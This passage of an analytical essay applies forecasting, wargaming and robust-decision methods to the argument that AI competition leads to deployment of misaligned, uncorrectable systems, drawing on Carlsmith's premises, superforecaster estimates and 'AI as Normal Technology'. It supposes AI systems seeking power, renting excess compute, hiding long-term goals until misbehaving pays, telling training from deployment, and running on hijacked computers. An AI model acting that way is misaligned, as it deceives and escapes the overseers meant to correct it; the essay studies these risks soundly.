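- Decide in advance how to average the predictions. With *AI 2027* this choice moved the result from about 60% to 84%.
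- Wait for the deadline before recording a miss, and keep old predictions in the record afterwards.
- If new evidence changes an estimate of the starting point, publish the score with both the old and the new figure.
- Report predictions about technology, politics and AI behaviour separately, so that success with one doesn't hide the absence of evidence about another.

At least two people with no stake in the result should grade the predictions without seeing each other's marks. Suppose two graders each mark 60% of the predictions as correct and agree on 70% of them. If they had marked at random at that same rate, they would still have agreed 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. Their agreement is therefore only (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 38%, of what was possible beyond chance, and the grading criteria are too vague.

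Graders also need a simple baseline, such as no change or a continuing trend, recorded before the results are in. A forecast's skill is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the baseline's error, so a forecast with skill above 0 beats the baseline. Against a baseline of no change, the survey's median for FrontierMath has a skill of 1 − 0.7 / 16.7, or 0.96. The scenario's prediction for SWE-bench Verified has a skill of 1 − 10.5 / 2.5, or −3.2, because the best score had moved only 2.5 points from 72% by mid-2025.

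## Applying the methods to an argument about AI risk

The story of Alder and Birch is one version of a broader argument that competition between AI developers leads one of them to deploy a misaligned system (one with goals its developers did not intend), which people then can't correct. An analyst can break this argument into steps, compare it with a rival story, test one step in a game and choose dated indicators for others. A government can then compare policies even if its advisers still disagree about how likely the disaster is.

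### The argument in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and estimates the chance that all six come true by 2070. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, later paid the firm Good Judgment to have superforecasters estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith published the superforecasters' May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

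| Step | Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Developers can build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best people at tasks that bring it | 65% | 80% | Judged by experts, with some measurements of current systems |
| Incentives | Developers have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | Judged by experts, with some measurements of revenue |
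| Alignment | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | Judged by experts |
| Damage | Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Judged by experts; the author chose the threshold |
| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | Judged by experts |
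| Catastrophe | This loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% | Chosen by the author, as a value judgement |
| All six | | 5% | 1% | |

These percentages are all estimates rather than measurements. Testers can measure what AI systems do today, and companies can count what customers pay, but such data leave a lot of room for judgement about 2070. Carlsmith also chose that date, and warns that the premises are too vague for a prediction market. Using low and high guesses for each step gives totals from about 1% to 40%. The capability step has probably become much more likely since 2021, and raising it to 95% would lift the total from 5% to 7.5%. Carlsmith's own total had passed 10% by May 2022.

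Comparing the two estimates step by step is more informative than comparing their totals. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the first four steps, whose probabilities multiply to a 14% chance of trillion-dollar damage on his figures and 10% on theirs. Their probabilities that such failures would then disempower humanity differ by a factor of eight. They also disagree about the last step, but Carlsmith considers that largely a question of ethics. Research meant to settle the dispute should therefore examine whether people could correct such a failure.

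The superforecasters' total is also five times the product of their six medians (0.2%). A group's median total doesn't have to equal the product of its medians, and some forecasters may have made the mistakes with chains of probabilities described earlier.

Carlsmith includes competition in his reasoning but doesn't give it a separate step. He expects the least responsible developers to start using risky systems and the others to feel pressure to follow. An analyst can make this testable by splitting the damage step into a deployment step, in which at least one developer releases a system despite signs that it may be misaligned, and a harm step, in which that system causes the damage. If deployment has an 80% chance, and harm has an 81% chance if deployment happens, the combined probability is about 65%, which matches Carlsmith's figure. The split is illustrative, and the calculations below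 use it with his original figures.

### A story in which the race does not end in disaster

A rival story should show at least one step of the argument failing and be about as detailed as the original, because detail makes a story more convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) provides material for one. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control. They see races to cut safety as an old problem that regulation can solve. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all had such races until regulators made them bear the costs of poor safety. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

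In a version of the story based on these ideas, Alder's research still speeds up in January, and Birch considers cutting its tests in March. But Birch's two largest customers, a bank and a hospital group, will buy only systems that have passed a three-month outside audit, so Birch keeps the long tests. In May it gives the new system a minor job managing a small budget for rented computers. The system rents ten times as many computers as it needs, and engineers find the flaw and fix it. Birch releases the system in September and still wins the bank's contract.

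The deployment step fails here because customers first try the system on a minor job. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that misreads its instructions would fail early. This check works only if a dangerous system misbehaves when little is at stake. Carlsmith describes a system with long-term goals that behaves well for years after its release because misbehaving isn't yet worth the risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related precondition, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Tests on real AI systems could show who is right.

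The rival story has gaps too. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI and focus mainly on how customers use AI. But Alder could use a misaligned system for its own research, where no bank would demand an audit. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, also objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

### A game about one decision

A game can inform the steps that depend on how companies and states react, but it can't show whether training produces misaligned goals. It can inform only part of the disempowerment step, because players can decide whether a government orders a shutdown but can't find out whether the shutdown would work.

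The deployment step suits a small game. Four players take the roles of Birch's chief executive, its head of safety, its largest investor and the government's technology minister. Alder's behaviour is scripted. Everyone except the minister receives a report on Birch's new system. In 3 of 200 trials, the system tried to get more computing power than its task needed, and nobody knows why. The company's players have 90 minutes to choose one of four options: release the system now, release a weaker version, test for three more months, or give the report to the minister, who then chooses among the other three. If they disagree, the chief executive decides.

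The organisers fix these rules beforehand and vary one premise. In a randomly chosen half of the games, Alder is about to release an equally good system, and in the other half it is a year behind. The briefings are otherwise identical. Players get no points for beating Alder, because rewarding racing would make races likely. The game ends with the decision, so the organisers don't have to rule on whether the system is really misaligned.

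Suppose the developer releases the full system in 30% of the games with a close rival and 10% of the others. The organisers would need about 62 games in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. They would also have to convert the rate for one developer into a rate for the whole industry, because the deployment step requires only one developer to take the risk. If five developers decide independently, the chance that at least one releases its system is 83% with close rivals (1 − 0.7⁵) and 41% without them (1 − 0.9⁵).

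That result would support both the 80% estimate for deployment and the claim that competition matters. If the rate were 10% in both conditions, the analyst would have reason to drop that claim and cut the deployment estimate to about 40%, which would roughly halve the total. A rate of 30% in both would leave the 80% unchanged but suggest that reducing competition would help little at this step. These conversions are rough because real developers watch one another and real executives may be more cautious than players.

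### Three indicators for 2027

Indicators can also cover steps that the game can't test. The three below have a deadline of 31 December 2027. Their probabilities and updates are illustrative, and a real team would collect its own from several forecasters.

| Indicator | Chance | Step and current figure | If it happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outside evaluator with access to a leading developer's internal evidence concludes that its best model is safe because of its goals, even without safeguards or limits on its abilities | 10% | Alignment, 40% | 22% | 42% |
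| One of the three highest-revenue American AI companies says it delayed a model's release by at least 30 days because tests found misaligned behaviour | 40% | Deployment, 80% | 74% | 84% |
| A developer or government agency confirms that an AI system ran for at least seven days on computers it had taken over without permission | 15% | Disempowerment, 40% | 57% | 37% |

The alignment step claims that safe systems are much harder to build, so a favourable evaluation lowers the figure for that step. A delayed release would show that one company can give up time in a race, though others might not. If a system kept running for a week on stolen computers, that would suggest that people are slow to correct failures. It would also be evidence about alignment, so the analyst would have to revise that step too.

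The analyst's updated figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average out to the current figure. For the third indicator, 0.15 × 57% + 0.85 × 37% = 40%. If the average came to 45%, the analyst would already expect to become more worried and should raise the estimate today. The rule also means that a quiet year counts as evidence. The total for the whole argument should fall slightly, from 5.1% to 4.7%, if the third event doesn't happen, and rise to 7.3% if it does, even before any change to the alignment step.

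### Choosing a policy without agreeing on the odds

A government may have to act before 2028, while its advisers still disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement to last. They consider estimates of AI risk too poorly grounded to settle it, and note that the estimates often vary by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that would stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions turned out to be wrong.

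Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a procedure for finding such policies. Analysts try each policy in many scenarios, often thousands in a computer model, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then revise it. They often compare policies by *regret*, the loss against the best policy for that scenario:

R(p, s) = max_q V(q, s) − V(p, s)

Here V(p, s) is the value of policy p in scenario s, and q ranges over all the policies on the list.

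The values in the next table are invented, and regret is shown in brackets. The first two policies reflect a conflict that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Restricting advanced AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market if AI is a normal technology. Open models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The third policy combines measures that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to help in either case.

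| Policy | AI is a normal technology | A serious failure that people correct | A system that people can't correct | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License only a few developers | 40 (50) | 60 (10) | 50 (0) | 50 |
| Promote open models | 90 (0) | 50 (20) | 0 (50) | 50 |
| Require incident reports and protect infrastructure | 80 (10) | 70 (0) | 30 (20) | 20 |

The third policy is best in only one scenario, but it never scores more than 20 points below the best choice. A government that wants to limit its largest regret can choose it without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

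Officials who do assign probabilities may also agree on the third policy. Suppose one official gives the three scenarios 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 30%, 20% and 50%. The first official's expected regret is 32 for licensing, 14 for open models and 10 for the third policy. The second official's figures are 17, 29 and 13. Both choose the third policy, although the second official considers an uncorrectable system two and a half times as likely as the first does.

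Probabilities still matter at the extremes. An official who is 90% sure that AI is a normal technology, and splits the rest equally, would do better with open models. The values in the table matter too. If incident reports and protected infrastructure were nearly useless against an uncorrectable system, and the 30 became −10, the third policy's largest regret would rise to 60, the highest of the three. Officials who can't agree on probabilities may find it just as hard to agree on values like these.

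Planners have started to use simpler versions of this approach. CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes twenty policy options meant to be robust across its five AI scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios for testing policies in the same way. Some "low-regret" policies would also produce evidence. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes asking leading AI companies to publish information about how far they have automated their own research. This would help forecasters judge how much time people would have to correct a failure.

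### Writing a story in which the policy works

A regret table doesn't explain how a policy would achieve the values it lists for that policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo published in October 2025, proposes testing a policy by having its supporters try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious weakness. Passing this test is only a minimum standard, and a policy that meets it may still not be worth adopting.

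The writers keep asking what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that nobody in the story has overlooked a better option for themselves. Turner and Kokotajlo apply these questions to the goal of beating China to AGI, a goal that leaves open what the winner would do with a one-year lead. They also consider making AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is using a possibly misaligned system internally, with a Chinese rival two months behind. Liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it is hard to see how it would change what the company does next.

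The same test can improve the third policy in the regret table. In May, Birch's testers see its system renting extra computers and report this within three days, as the new law requires. The regulator warns the companies that rent out computers, and they block the system when it tries again in June. But Birch can avoid having to make such reports by testing less, because it only has to report what it finds. The story becomes plausible only if outsiders test the system too, so the law should require that. Somebody also has to pay for protecting the infrastructure, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in this kind of resilience.

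Turner and Kokotajlo's team found a similar gap in its own plans while writing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so it added, earlier in the story, an urgent programme to develop it. In the finished scenario, which the team calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the two countries monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040.

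The scenario applies the equilibrium test unevenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. This is a reasonable way to find out what a wise government should do, but it doesn't explain why a government would do it. One reader pointed out that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, although it would have strong political reasons to. Another objected to the equilibrium test itself because leaders often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan may depend on irrational behaviour if its authors give reasons to expect it.

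### Objections to the procedure

These tables can make guesses look rigorous, especially the totals. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so a reader who remembers only "5%" would be misled. Turner and Kokotajlo concede that writing a concrete scenario can also make its authors more confident while they stay confused about the parts they skipped. The individual steps in the tables are less misleading than the totals, since breaking the estimate down showed that Carlsmith and the superforecasters mostly disagree about what happens after the damage. Authors can limit the problem by publishing a range for the total and stating the basis of each figure beside it.

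The time these methods take is easier to assess. The game above needs 124 runs with four players each, or 744 hours of the players' time, before anybody analyses the results. *AI 2040* took up most of its team's time for a year. But an analyst can write down the steps and a rival story in a few days, and Turner and Kokotajlo think that even a one-page scenario is better than none.

The expensive parts are worthwhile only if they could change a decision. In the regret example, the first official would switch to open models if their estimate of the chance of an uncorrectable system fell from 20% to below 10%, with normal technology becoming correspondingly more likely. The second would switch to licensing if their estimate rose from 50% to above 57%. If no plausible result of the game would move either official that far, the organisers can skip the game, at least for this decision.

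Probably the most serious objection is that the procedure may favour stories that are easy to play. A boardroom argument over a release date makes a good game, but misaligned goals that form during training don't, and neither do decades of slow adoption, rising inequality or growing dependence on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such gradual harms more important than a sudden catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. A team could spend its whole budget on Birch's boardroom, learn nothing about the alignment step, and conclude that competition is the main problem because it was the part they had played. Before designing a game, the team should therefore divide its budget among the steps according to how much each could change the conclusion. For this argument, much of the money would go to testing AI systems for hidden goals and finding out whether anyone could shut one down.
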